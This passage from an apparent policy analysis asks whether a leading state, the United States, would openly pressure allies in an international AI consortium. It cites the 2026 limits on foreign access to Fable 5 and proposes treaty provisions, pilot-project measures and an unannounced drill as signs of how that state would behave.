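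According to the theory, a leading state hides or softens its overrides because it values the organization's legitimacy. Some American actions in 2026 were much more open. The government stopped foreign access to Fable 5 with a written order, and the MATCH Act would write into law an ultimatum to two allies. After the order, the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote "America First. Always", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

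This is fairly strong evidence that the United States will openly pressure allies over AI when it has legal authority at home. It is weaker evidence of how the United States would act in a consortium, because the allies had no treaty for it to break. American leaders may still weigh the political consequences, since the restrictions on Fable 5 ended in less than three weeks.

The leading state could also start with private pressure and turn to open pressure later. Private influence is less risky while the allies still supply chips and money. Once the leading state had a model that it believed gave it a lasting advantage, it would have less reason to protect the organization's reputation. In the invented case, secrecy lasted only until the military had its copy of the model. After that, the United States could have admitted everything and kept using the model.

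Even so, the distinction affects which safeguards are useful. Publicity and independent reviews work only if the leading state fears embarrassment. If it does not, the allies would have to physically control something it still needs.

### Signs to look for

A draft treaty would give allies some early evidence of whether the leading state would accept limits on its control. A long list of penalties would not be very reassuring. Stone summarizes research by Marcoux and Urpelainen, who argue that influential states accept many enforcement clauses only because nobody can credibly use them. The table lists provisions that a state would be less likely to accept if it did not intend to comply.

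| Provision | Would support the forecast | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of models | Managers decide | Six founders must agree |
| Disputes over what counts as a major decision | A simple majority decides | A neutral panel decides |
| Danger reports | They go to the host first | All founders receive them together |
| Second half of the data centres | Any founder may host it | It must be outside the United States |
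| Allied chip supplies | Delivered or promised in advance | Delivered in stages while inspections continue |

A pilot project could provide better evidence because observers could watch how people behaved. Belfield's plan has several phases, and other AI projects would join fully only if the partnership made satisfactory progress. During an early phase, members could record how long clearances took for each nationality and whether American officials received test results first. They could also count the proposals that managers dropped after private talks with one government.

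Before each decision, every government should privately record how much it cares about the result. Observers could then test Stone's account, in which exceptions depend on the leading state's stakes, against Kleine's, in which they depend on members' problems at home.

A pilot with no overrides would not prove much. If the leading state overrode 2% of decisions, there would be a 45% chance of seeing no overrides in 40 decisions. If it overrode 15%, the chance would be about 0.2%. But both figures hold only if the pilot's decisions matter as much as later ones, and its first models would probably be less valuable than those that followed.

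The members could learn more from an unannounced drill. An independent team could insert a fake result showing that a model had a dangerous military ability, then time how long the news took to reach each capital. The team could also test whether allied staff kept their access and whether three founders could stop the machines before someone made a copy of the model.

Other signs would support the rival forecasts. An American government that planned to stay out would probably make separate deals with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea and refuse to discuss shared votes. One that planned to rely on open pressure might sign a treaty but insist on keeping the right to restrict foreign access under its own law.
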